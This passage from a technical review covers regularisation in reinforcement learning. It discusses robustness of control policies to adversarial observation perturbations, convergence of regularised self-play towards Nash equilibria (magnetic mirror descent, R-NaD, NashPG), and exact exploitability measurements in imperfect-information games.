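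They derive similar bounds for two other methods. Radial trains the policy on the worst action probabilities that an attacker could force on it, which are the lowest possible for good actions and the highest possible for bad ones. WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate the return under attack and favours actions with high estimates. Each bound is the method's own loss plus a multiple of the total variation distance. Since this distance is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, the program can penalise KL divergence instead.

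Andam and colleagues use these bounds to explain why Radial and WocaR-RL work better with SA-Reg added. The bounds are a reasonable motivation for the combination, but lowering a loose upper bound may not lower the actual loss. The experiments are better evidence that the combination helps.

### Learning the weight of the penalty

The weight of such a penalty is hard to choose, and developers usually find it by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerance Δ for the return lost under attack, as a fraction of the current return, and adjust the weight λ during training:

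λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (C − Δ)).

C is the program's estimate of the upper bound on the loss. With a return of 5,000 and a tolerance of 20%, Δ is 1,000, and λ rises whenever C exceeds Δ. SAC adjusts its temperature automatically in much the same way, but to control entropy instead of robustness. Two of the new methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, apply the λ rule to SA-Reg and to Radial with SA-Reg, respectively. A third, RaC-Mono, is related to WocaR-RL and requires that the return under attack never falls from one update to the next.

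All the methods used PPO and trained for 2 million steps. The researchers then tested each selected agent against 2,328 attackers per task, each trained with different settings to defeat that agent. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers. The table gives each agent's ordinary score and then its lowest score against three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
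|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
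| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved the worst score of both Radial and WocaR-RL on every task, by more than 4,000 points in two cases. On its own, SA-Reg left the Walker2d agent with only 7% of its ordinary score. The learned weight did much better than plain SA-Reg on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but made little difference on Hopper. RaC-Radial beat Radial with SA-Reg on two tasks and lost on HalfCheetah. Each comparison is between single agents that the researchers selected partly for their performance under attack, so the results show what each method can achieve rather than how it typically performs.

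The tolerance is easier to interpret than λ, but it still needs tuning. Against one family of attacks on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial scored 888 with a tolerance of 10% and 4,680 with 20%. The tolerance also isn't guaranteed to hold in practice. The RaC-Radial agent for Hopper was trained with a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its score. Andam and colleagues leave part of the bound out of C to keep training stable, and they prove only a limit on how far the constraint can be violated.

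### An attacker inside the critic

Training an adversary alongside SAC is hard because SAC learns from stored experience, while the adversary needs data from an agent that stays fixed. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this problem with VALT (virtual alternative training). The adversary's expected return is the negative of the agent's, so the agent's critic can also rate the attacks.

They give the attacker a regulariser of its own, a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random errors within the ball. The best attack is then a softmax with the sign reversed:

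ν(s̃|s) ∝ p(s̃|s) exp(−V(s,s̃)/α′),

where p is the uniform distribution, α′ is the attacker's temperature, and V(s,s̃) is the agent's soft value if it acts on s̃ when the true state is s. If two false observations would leave the agent with values of 10 and 8, the attacker chooses the second with probability 0.88 at α′ = 1 and 0.62 at α′ = 4.

In each update, the program samples a false observation from an approximation of this attacker, chooses the agent's action based on that observation, and evaluates the action in the true state. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate the softmax attacker, while VALT-EPS mixes random errors with the worst error that two gradient steps can find. Neither version needs extra interaction with the environment, and both usually include SA-Reg.

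The researchers compared VALT with SAC plus SA-Reg and with a version of ATLA that trains a PPO adversary against a SAC agent. Training with the explicit adversary took several times as many steps, yet the resulting agent's worst score was below that of SA-Reg on three of the four tasks. They suspect that the two learners are hard to keep in balance, and that VALT is more stable because neither player has to commit fully to its best choice. On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS had a worst score of 4,647, against 2,026 for SA-Reg and −51 for plain SAC. On Walker2d, however, SA-Reg alone had a higher worst score than the better VALT version, 5,180 against 4,981.

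The comparison also shows that an entropy reward doesn't reliably replace or strengthen the penalty. Plain SAC, which has an entropy reward but no simulated attacker, lost only 7% of its ordinary score on Hopper in the worst case. Nakanishi and colleagues connect such results with Eysenbach and Levine's argument that maximum-entropy RL makes policies robust. But plain SAC's score fell from 5,866 to 337 on Walker2d and from 6,583 to −1,953 on Ant, a four-legged robot whose observations contain 111 numbers. Adding SA-Reg to SAC worked better than adding it to PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but worse on HalfCheetah and Ant.

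### What happened without the penalty

The researchers trained both versions of VALT without SA-Reg to test whether VALT still needs it. The table gives the worst score across eight kinds of attack.

| Task | VALT-EPS with SA-Reg | VALT-EPS without | VALT-SOFT with SA-Reg | VALT-SOFT without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,647 | 2,416 | 3,584 | 3,329 |
| Hopper | 3,212 | 1,391 | 2,986 | 650 |
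| Walker2d | 323 | 3,442 | 2,838 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 1,487 | 741 | 2,757 | 74 |

The penalty mattered most for VALT-SOFT on Ant. Without it, the robot's ordinary score fell from 6,719 to 3,293, and its worst score was close to zero. The researchers suggest that the agent may be unable to counter attacks on so many inputs without some smoothing, or that the attacker may fail to learn because the values it relies on change too abruptly from one observation to the next.

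They describe the effect on Hopper and Walker2d as relatively small, which is true of the ordinary scores (they changed by about 3% or less) but not of the worst ones. On Hopper, removing the penalty let one attacker reduce VALT-SOFT's score to 650, while the other seven left it above 3,200. On Walker2d, removing the penalty improved the worst score of both versions. Each figure comes from 20 episodes with one policy, the median of eight training runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

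A penalty can also appear to make a policy robust only because the policy has not been tested against a strong enough attacker. On Walker2d, PPO with SA-Reg scored about 4,100 against an adversary trained with PPO but 293 against the same type of adversary trained with SAC, even though both were limited to the same perturbation ball.

### The cost of steady actions

Smoothness can make a policy worse at its task. In the SAC experiments, adding SA-Reg lowered the ordinary score on HalfCheetah from 10,985 to 6,350, although on Walker2d it cost almost nothing. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, analyse this cost for a stricter rule that limits how strongly the policy can react to any small change in any state. They define the price of robustness as

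T(L) = (lowest expected loss with sensitivity at most L) − (lowest expected loss with no limit).

Sensitivity here is the largest factor by which the policy can amplify a small change in its input. Reducing sensitivity equally for all inputs makes the policy harder to mislead with irrelevant changes, but can also make it react too weakly to changes that matter.

Their remedy is to limit sensitivity only in the directions that an attack takes. The program simulates an attack of K gradient steps and penalises

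(1/K) Σ ‖G(s + δₖ) uₖ‖²,

where δₖ is the perturbation so far, uₖ is the direction of the next step, and G is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each part of the action changes with each part of the observation. Every policy that satisfies the global limit also satisfies a directional one of the same size, so the best policy under the directional limit is at least as good. Mumcu and Yilmaz prove that the new rule sometimes permits more policies. They don't prove that the extra policies perform better, and they report no experiments.

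How much the remedy helps depends on the direction of the attack. Suppose a change in a policy's first input changes the first part of its action by 5 times as much, while a change in its second input changes the second part by the same amount. If the loss depends equally on both parts, the attack mostly changes the first input and is amplified 4.9 times, so the directional penalty is almost as strict as the global one. If the loss at that point depends only on the second part, the attack changes only the second input and the amplification is 1. An attacker with a different goal could still exploit the first input, because the penalty covers only the directions tried in training.

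Mumcu and Yilmaz have language-model agents in mind, but their perturbation represents a sudden change in a shared environment, such as a spike in demand from other agents, rather than a hostile prompt.

### Attacks that raise entropy

An attacker can also try to make a policy more random at the wrong moment. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARB4WM* on four agents with world models, which are networks that predict how the environment will change. The agents control simulated robots from camera images and remember a compressed summary of what they have seen. The attacker knows everything about the agent and alters the pixels slightly with one of five aims: increase the policy's entropy, change its action distribution, lower the agent's estimate of future reward, distort its memory, or make its observations conflict with its predictions.

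The benchmark scores each agent by its average performance over several sizes of perturbation, on a scale where 1 is full marks. On ten robot-arm tasks, an agent called R2-Dreamer scored 0.87 with random noise in its images and 0.47 under the entropy attack, its lowest score for any of the five. Raising entropy was the most damaging aim in 28 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, second only to lowering the estimate of future reward, which was the most damaging in 32.

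R2-Dreamer also scored higher when the entropy attack altered fewer images. On four control tasks, its score was 0.50 when the attack altered every image, 0.74 when it altered every second image and 0.94 when it altered every fourth. The researchers suggest that frequent clean images let the agent correct its memory.

These results aren't evidence against training with an entropy bonus, because maximum-entropy training can keep a policy precise where mistakes would lose a lot of reward, whereas this attack increases randomness wherever the attacker can. The altered images may also shift the average action or corrupt the agent's memory, so the extra randomness may not cause the harm.

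### Attackers outside the ball

Training against a force or action adversary prepares the agent for disturbances of that kind, up to the strength the adversary had in training. SA-Reg protects against small observation errors, including deliberate ones, but only to the extent that it keeps the agent's actions steady. Unlike SA-Reg, ATLA and VALT also account for the later reward lost to those errors. The directional penalty protects against a still narrower range of errors, those like the ones in the simulated attack.

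An attacker within the ball can plan, but it can only make small changes to what the agent observes. An opponent in a game changes the actual situation, and the agent may observe that change accurately. The best response to a small change can also be abrupt. If a goalkeeper shifts slightly from left to right, the kicker's best shot switches from one corner to the other, and a smoothness penalty discourages this switch.

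Smoothness also does not make a policy unpredictable. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock, whatever they see, has a smoothness penalty of zero for a ball of any size. A player who always chooses among the three moves with equal probability also has a penalty of zero, so the penalty would not steer training towards this unexploitable mixture at any weight.

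## How regularisation makes self-play converge

Self-play, unlike a smoothness penalty, can push a policy towards the right mixture of actions, because the opponent keeps adjusting to the policy. But in games that require randomness, plain self-play tends to circle the equilibrium without settling on it. Adding an entropy or KL term makes training converge, though in most games to a point slightly away from the equilibrium. Researchers have found ways to remove this error, but their proofs mostly apply to games small enough to store in a table.

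### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Suppose the row player gets 2 if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and −1 if the choices differ, and the column player gets the opposite. If the row player chooses heads with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is

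5pq − 2p − 2q + 1.

The row player earns 5q − 2 more from heads than from tails, so heads is better for them when q is above 0.4. The column player earns 5p − 2 less from heads than from tails, so tails is better for them when p is above 0.4. In the only Nash equilibrium, both play heads 40% of the time, and the row player averages 0.2 per round, which is the value of the game.

When both players learn by self-play, each has a score for heads, log(p/(1 − p)) for the row player and log(q/(1 − q)) for the column player. At every update, the row player adds η(5q − 2) to its score and the column player subtracts η(5p − 2), where η is the step size. If both start at 50%, the row player shifts towards heads and the column player shifts towards tails. Once the column player's share of heads falls below 40%, the row player does better with tails and starts to shift towards it. When the row player's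 share of heads also falls below 40%, the column player shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

With very small steps, the path is a closed loop. Each player's distance from equilibrium can be measured by the KL divergence of its equilibrium policy from its current policy. When one player's distance grows, the other's shrinks by the same amount, so the total stays constant. On this loop, the row player's share of heads swings between 27% and 54%. At 27%, the row player would earn 0.39 less per round than the value of the game against an opponent who always plays heads. A player who tossed a fair coin would earn at worst 0.2 less than that value.

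Larger steps carry the policies further from the equilibrium with each loop, because each update overshoots the loop slightly. With η = 0.1, a small loop takes about 52 updates and ends about 45% further from the equilibrium than it began.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved that this behaviour extends beyond matching pennies. They studied "follow the regularised leader" learning rules, in which each player favours the actions with the highest total payoffs so far. The regulariser in these rules only turns accumulated payoffs into probabilities and leaves the rewards unchanged. In two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the policies repeatedly return close to their starting point. The proof shows that the learning process preserves volume,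 so a region of policies can never shrink to a single point.

### Averaging over training

The current policy never settles, but its average over time converges. After one full loop, the row player's score is back where it started, so the changes 5q − 2 averaged zero. The column player's average share of heads is therefore 40%, and the same argument applies to the row player. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), long a standard method for poker, relies on this kind of averaging.

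The average helps only if the developer can use it. In matching pennies, the developer can record p after every update and average the values. A neural network has no such record, and averaging the parameters of many networks doesn't average their policies. The developer can instead store old networks and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate the average. Neural fictitious self-play, which uses imitation, keeps two data sets that Perolat and colleagues put at 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Policy Optimization for Continuous-action Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Tasks and Games*, also found that learning an average policy this way could be less efficient.

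If the developer deploys the latest network instead of the average policy, the proof that the average converges does not apply. Much of the later research therefore aims for last-iterate convergence, where the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

### Turning the loop into a spiral

Perolat and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by changing the reward. If player 1 chooses action a and player 2 chooses action b, player 1 receives

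r(a,b) − α log [π₁(a)/ρ₁(a)] + α log [π₂(b)/ρ₂(b)],

and player 2 receives the negative of this. On average, each player pays a KL penalty for leaving its reference policy ρ and collects the other player's penalty. The game therefore remains zero-sum. The opponent's penalty doesn't depend on player 1's own choice, so it has no effect on which reply is best.

With a uniform reference, the row player's update in matching pennies becomes η(5q − 2 − α × score). The extra term pulls the score towards zero, which means 50% heads, and pulls harder the further away the score is. A matching term acts on the column player's score. The total distance that stayed constant before now shrinks, so the players' strategies spiral inwards instead of looping.

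Perolat and colleagues prove that the distance to the new fixed point falls at least as fast as e^(−αt), where t is training time in the limit of very small steps. In games with several moves, this rate holds for a version of the reward that divides each penalty by the probability that the other players and chance allow the position to arise. The version above omits this division, so it is easier to use with sampled games, but its guaranteed rate can be slower.

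The temperature α strongly affects how fast self-play converges. Close to the fixed point in the example, each turn of the spiral reduces the distance to that point to less than 1% of its previous value at α = 1, but only to 59% at α = 0.1.

### Where the spiral ends

The fixed point is a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In it, each player chooses better actions more often, but not always. With an entropy term and a single decision, each player uses a softmax policy based on what its actions earn against the other player's softmax policy. In the matching pennies example, the conditions are

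log [p/(1 − p)] = (5q − 2)/α,

log [q/(1 − q)] = −(5p − 2)/α.

The table gives the solutions. The last column shows how far a best response pushes the row player's payoff below the value of the game.

| Temperature | Row player's heads | Column player's heads | Row player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (no regularisation) | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| α = 0.1 | 40.9% | 39.3% | 0.017 |
| α = 1 | 48.9% | 39.1% | 0.177 |
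| α = 10 | 51.1% | 48.6% | 0.222 |
| Uniform policies | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.200 |

At α = 1, training converges quickly to a policy that is barely harder to exploit than flipping a fair coin. At α = 10, the row player does slightly worse than flipping a fair coin. Convergence is therefore not evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

The column player chooses heads about 39% of the time at both α = 0.1 and α = 1, while the row player's share of heads changes by eight percentage points, because each player's probabilities have to balance the other's incentives. Without the entropy term, the column player is willing to choose heads 40% of the time as long as heads and tails earn the same. Adding the term would move the column player towards 50% unless tails earned more. At α = 1, tails has to earn 0.44 more than heads to keep the column player at 39%, which requires the row player to choose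 heads more often than it would without the entropy term.

The error disappears if the reference is already an equilibrium, as the uniform policy is in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Testing on such a game could therefore make a regulariser look better than it is.

A softer equilibrium is sometimes useful, for example in designing computer opponents that people can beat. For this purpose, *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) gives each player a KL penalty with its own adjustable weight. It proves that the resulting game has a single value and that a soft version of value iteration converges to it. But a developer who needs a policy that resists a determined opponent should treat the shift in equilibrium that regularisation causes as an error and remove it.

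### Magnetic mirror descent

The obvious way to reduce the error is to lower the temperature, but this makes training slower and less stable. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give a convergence result that shows how much slower. They call their method magnetic mirror descent and the reference policy ρ the magnet. At each update, a player moves to the policy that maximises

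Σ π(a) qₜ(a) − α KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ),

where qₜ(a) is what action a currently earns and πₜ is the current policy. The two penalties have different effects. The first pulls towards the magnet throughout training and moves the point where training ends. The second only discourages large steps. It vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it has no effect on the end point.

With a finite number of actions, the new policy has an exact formula:

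πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) exp(η qₜ(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

In matching pennies with a uniform magnet, each update adds the step size η times the advantage of heads to the player's score (the log-odds of heads), then divides the result by 1 + αη, where α is the regularisation strength. With α = 1, η = 0.25 and both players starting at 50% heads, heads is initially worth 0.5 more than tails to the row player. The row player's score therefore becomes 0.125/1.25 = 0.1, or 52.5% heads, while the column player moves to 47.5%. After a second update they are at 53.9% and 44.9%, and they then spiral towards 48.9% and 39.1%.

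Sokota and colleagues prove that each update divides the KL divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the current policies by at least 1 + ηα, if the step size η is at most α/L². In a game with one simultaneous move, L can be the largest absolute payoff, which is 2 here. At a temperature of α = 1, the largest permitted step is 0.25, and 21 updates are enough to reduce the divergence a hundredfold. At α = 0.1, the largest permitted step is 0.025, and the same guarantee takes about 1,840 updates, almost ninety times as many.

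The condition on η is sufficient but not necessary. In this game, the policies still converge locally with a step size of 0.1 at α = 0.1, although that is four times what the condition allows. At α = 0.05 the same step size is too large, and the policies spiral outwards. If α is zero, the proof does not guarantee convergence at any step size.

An entropy bonus can have much the same effect. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses a version of magnetic mirror descent from Rudolph and colleagues in which the magnet is fixed and uniform, so the first penalty becomes an entropy bonus. PPO's clipped updates take the place of the second penalty. A developer who trains PPO by self-play with an entropy bonus is therefore using something close to magnetic mirror descent. The bonus, added to help exploration, also damps the cycles, but it leaves the error described above unless its weight falls during training.

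### Lowering the temperature during training

A compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. Early updates can then be large and stable, and later ones remove the error. Perolat and colleagues reduced α exponentially from 1 to a chosen final value. They found that this worked in practice but warned that training could diverge if the final value was too low. Sokota and colleagues lowered the step size along with the temperature.

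The schedule for lowering α is hard to get right when the program estimates payoffs from sampled games. *Nash Policy Gradient* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pull towards the reference weakens as α falls, but the sampling noise does not. Eventually the noise outweighs the pull, and the policies may start to cycle again or diverge. A developer can reduce the noise by taking smaller steps or playing more games per update, but both slow training.

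### Moving the reference instead

The error comes from the distance between the reference and the equilibrium, so the other remedy is to keep α fixed and move the reference closer to the equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues first solve the regularised game with a uniform reference. They then use the solution as the reference for a new regularised game, solve that, and repeat.

The table applies this to the matching pennies example, with α = 1 throughout.

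| Games solved | Row player's heads | Column player's heads | Row player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 48.9% | 39.1% | 0.177 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 35.4% | 0.063 |
| 3 | 39.0% | 36.6% | 0.030 |
| 4 | 37.9% | 39.1% | 0.064 |
| 5 | 38.7% | 40.7% | 0.040 |
| 6 | 39.8% | 40.9% | 0.007 |

After six rounds the row player's loss is less than half of what it was at α = 0.1 with a fixed reference, and the temperature never fell below 1. The loss doesn't fall every round, though, because the solutions themselves spiral inwards. It doubles between the third and fourth rounds because the row player's share of heads falls past 40% to 37.9% before turning back. A developer who measured exploitability after the fourth round might wrongly conclude that training had started to fail.

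What does fall every time is the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current solution. Yu and colleagues prove that this divergence drops by at least the divergence between the new solution and the old reference:

KL(equilibrium‖old reference) ≥ KL(equilibrium‖new solution) + KL(new solution‖old reference),

where each term adds up both players' divergences. In the first round of the example, the left side is 0.040 and the terms on the right are 0.016 and 0.024. Progress can stop only when the new solution equals the old reference, and they prove that this happens only at a Nash equilibrium. Since the solution also varies continuously with the reference, the sequence has to converge to an equilibrium.

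The earlier theorem by Perolat and colleagues assumed that every equilibrium gives all actions some probability. This excludes any game with a move that no sensible player would make, such as folding an unbeatable hand in poker. They conjectured that the assumption was unnecessary. The proof by Yu and colleagues drops this assumption and also allows for several equilibria. It still assumes that each intermediate solution gives every action some probability, which entropy-based methods ensure.

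### Regularised Nash dynamics

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the moving reference into an algorithm for large games, called regularised Nash dynamics or R-NaD. Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, and its game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ states. R-NaD repeats three steps:

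1. Change the reward by adding the log-ratio terms for both players, with the current reference.
2. Train until the policies reach the fixed point of the changed game.
3. Make the fixed point the new reference.

One example is ordinary matching pennies, where a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and the equilibrium is 50% heads. The starting reference is deliberately poor, with 99.9% heads for both players, and the temperature is 0.2. The first fixed point is 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. The next two games, solved in the same way, have fixed points of 47% and 39%, and then 48% and 50%.

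The Stratego program DeepNash replaces the exact calculations with a neural network. It plays against itself, estimates the value of each action from the recorded games, and adjusts the network's action scores to approximate the training in step 2. After a fixed number of updates, it treats the current policy as the fixed point, whether or not training has converged. It then moves gradually from the old modified reward to the new one, so that the rewards the network is trained to predict don't change suddenly.

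The softmax also gives every legal move some probability, even obvious blunders. This is a problem in Stratego because games often last hundreds of moves, and a player that blunders with probability 0.001 on each move has a 26% chance of blundering at least once in 300 moves. DeepNash therefore removes very small probabilities and rounds the rest during a final phase of training, and it filters out remaining clear mistakes during play. The convergence proof for R-NaD does not cover these corrections, which were applied to the policy that people played against.

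### Nash Policy Gradient

Yu and colleagues simplify the approach so that it fits ordinary policy-gradient training. Their method, NashPG, keeps two networks per player, the current policy π and the reference ρ. Each player uses policy-gradient updates to increase

expected return − α E[KL(π(·|o)‖ρ(·|o))],

where o is what the player observes at each decision. After a period of training, the program copies the current policy into the reference and continues. α stays large throughout. Each player can update its policy without reasoning about the other's, and the program doesn't have to store older policies.

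The theoretical version solves each regularised game completely with magnetic mirror descent before it moves the reference. It represents a strategy as a probability distribution over complete plans, each of which specifies an action for every situation that could arise. Twenty situations with two actions each already give about a million plans. NashPG instead uses action probabilities for each situation, a step that Yu and colleagues describe as inspired by the theory, not derived from it. They report that NashPG converges in practice.

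This gap may explain why recent papers disagree about what is known. *NashDreamer* states that its authors know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet or a falling temperature. Yet Yu and colleagues prove convergence for a changing magnet, provided that the program solves each game completely before the magnet changes. Nobody seems to have proved convergence for the usual practice of training a neural network and moving the magnet on a fixed schedule.

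### How good the reference has to be

A poor reference could also do harm if the developer keeps it fixed. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, prove a limit on this harm. Let ε be the sum of what the two players' best-responding opponents could gain against the reference policies, which is twice the exploitability defined earlier. Then the same sum for the regularised equilibrium is at most

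ε + R √(4ε/α),

where R is the largest payoff in absolute terms.

The proof starts from the fact that each player could have kept its reference policy and incurred no penalty, so its penalty can't exceed the payoff it gains by leaving the reference. When we add the two players' gains, most of the payoffs cancel, and what remains is at most ε. The two KL divergences therefore add up to at most ε/α. Pinsker's inequality completes the proof, because it shows that a small KL divergence implies a small difference in probabilities.

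If the reference is an equilibrium, ε is zero and the regularised solution is also unexploitable at any temperature. If ε is small but not zero, the square root makes the bound weak. In the matching pennies example with α = 1, a reference with ε = 0.001 guarantees only that total exploitability is at most 0.127. The uniform reference has ε = 0.5, which gives a bound of 3.3, more than any pair of policies could lose. The actual total at the regularised equilibrium is about 0.2. The bound is more useful for showing that a strong reference limits exploitability than for estimating it.

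Kubicek and colleagues consider programs that keep training during a game, starting from a finished policy. This is risky if the program assumes that the opponent has played its equilibrium strategy so far. In the example, if the column player chooses heads 40% of the time, the row player earns 0.2 whatever it does. A program that only maximised reward could just as well switch to always playing heads, which loses 1.2 to an opponent who notices. With a KL penalty, departing from the reference policy is penalised and earns no extra reward, so the program keeps that policy. But the bound covers only training on the whole game. If the program retrains for one part of the game and keeps its old policy elsewhere, exploitability can rise further than the bound allows.

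### A proof for policy gradients in games with several moves

Most of these guarantees concern single decisions or an unusual way of writing down strategies. In an extensive-form game, such as poker, players move in turn and may not see everything that has happened. Reaching a given position takes several choices in a row, so the chance of reaching it is a product of probabilities. The expected payoff is therefore not a simple function of the probabilities at each decision, and a gradient method might get stuck.

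The sequence form avoids this difficulty by recording the probability of each series of a player's own actions. If a player bets with probability 0.5 and then raises with probability 0.4, the sequence form records 0.5 for betting and 0.2 for betting and then raising. Each player's expected payoff is linear in these numbers, as it is in matching pennies. Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent converges for extensive-form games written this way. The update also converged in their tests when they applied it separately at each decision, as a reinforcement learning program would, but they had no proof for that case.

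In *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Kalogiannis and Farina (2025) proved that, for policies in this per-decision form, regularised policy gradients bring the current policies to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The number of updates and sampled games needed is polynomial in the accuracy required and the size of the game. The result covers three methods, two of which use softmax policies with an entropy term.

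The argument uses the sequence form, but the program doesn't need to store it. The payoff is well behaved as a function of the sequence-form numbers. As long as every position can still be reached, small changes in those numbers correspond to small changes in the policy, so the payoff has no misleading flat spots as a function of the policy either. The regulariser strengthens this property enough that the gradient is large whenever a player is far from its best regularised reply. The two players then take turns updating with different step sizes. The faster learner stays close to a best response, so the slower one in effect improves its worst-case result.

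The theorem requires both players to explore so that every position stays reachable. Before each game, each player tosses a biased coin. On heads, it picks one of its possible situations at random and plays the actions that lead there. The policies must also give each action at least a minimum probability. Training takes more updates when the probability of heads or this minimum is lower. A more accurate equilibrium requires weaker regularisation, which slows training further.

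The number of updates can also grow with 2 to the power of the longest possible game, measured in moves. Kalogiannis and Farina argue that this is still polynomial in the size of the game tree, because the tree's height grows only logarithmically with its size. That holds for trees that keep branching to the end, but not for a game in which one choice at every turn ends play, where the height can be proportional to the size. Even a polynomial in the size of the tree is of little practical use for Stratego. With 100 moves, the factor is about 10³⁰. The theorem shows that policy gradients can in principle reach an equilibrium, and Kalogiannis and Farina expect better analysis to reduce the number of updates required.

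### From tables to neural networks

In all the convergence proofs above for games with discrete actions, the program can adjust the policy in one situation without changing it in another. A neural network shares its parameters across situations, so an update that improves play with a strong hand may alter play with a weak one. The exact update of magnetic mirror descent may require probabilities that no setting of the network's parameters can produce in every situation, so programs take a few gradient steps towards that update instead.

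Many of the proofs also assume exact payoffs. Kalogiannis and Farina allow for sampled games, but need large batches at each update. A network adds further errors when it estimates the value of an action, and these may not average out, because the program uses the same faulty estimates to decide what to play next.

Choosing the step size, η, is also difficult. Qin and colleagues extend the convergence result of Sokota and colleagues to continuous actions, and their practical algorithm is SAC with an added penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Their theorem requires such a small η that the penalty's weight, 1/η, causes numerical instability, so they only make the weight much larger than α. Sokota and colleagues tuned the temperature and step-size schedules for their deep-learning experiments by trial and error.

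These methods still give developers a reason to expect self-play to settle near an equilibrium, which they don't have without regularisation. But with a neural network, the training curve could be stable because the policy has reached a Nash equilibrium, because it has reached a quantal response equilibrium far from a Nash equilibrium, or because the network's errors happen to balance. To tell which has happened, a developer has to train an opponent against the finished policy.

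## What exploitability measurements show when regularisation is weak or missing

Training an opponent against a finished policy gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a better opponent might exist. In games of moderate size, a program can calculate the best opponent exactly. Rudolph and colleagues did this for thousands of trained policies and found that exploitability depended heavily on the size of the entropy bonus, and that the best sizes were well above the usual ones. However, none of their policy-gradient runs left the bonus out, and the experiments that did measured win rates instead of exploitability.

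### Five games with an exact worst case

Finding the best reply to a fixed policy is a single-agent problem. A program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the game and choosing the best action in each information state, which is everything a player has seen and done so far. This becomes difficult when there are many information states. Many earlier studies measured exploitability on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with only 936 of them. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that stores policies in the compact sequence form and computes payoffs only when it needs them. The software evaluates a policy in the larger games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

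| Game | Information states | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two dice each, five faces) | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In Dark Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. As in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, neither sees the other's moves. A player who tries to claim an occupied cell must choose another, except in the "abrupt" version, where the player loses the turn. In Liar's Dice, the players roll in secret and make ever higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other.

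Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms. Three were policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus: PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (a variant of PPO with an extra training phase). The fourth was R-NaD, which was used to train the Stratego program DeepNash. The other three were neural fictitious self-play, ESCHER (a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation) and PSRO (policy-space response oracles). PSRO builds a population of policies by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of the existing ones.

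For each game and algorithm, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with three training runs each. They then trained ten new policies with each of the five best combinations, because the best of 50 may have scored well partly by luck. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The three policy-gradient methods produced the least exploitable policies, with little difference between them. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. With PSRO, the median exploitability across combinations of settings was about 0.99 or higher in all four board games. The maximum is 1, which is the exploitability of a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock.

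Even the better methods remained exploitable. Rudolph and colleagues tested their version of magnetic mirror descent and measured an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means the opponent wins 60% of the time. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation that stores the whole policy in a table reached about 0.001 or less in both games.

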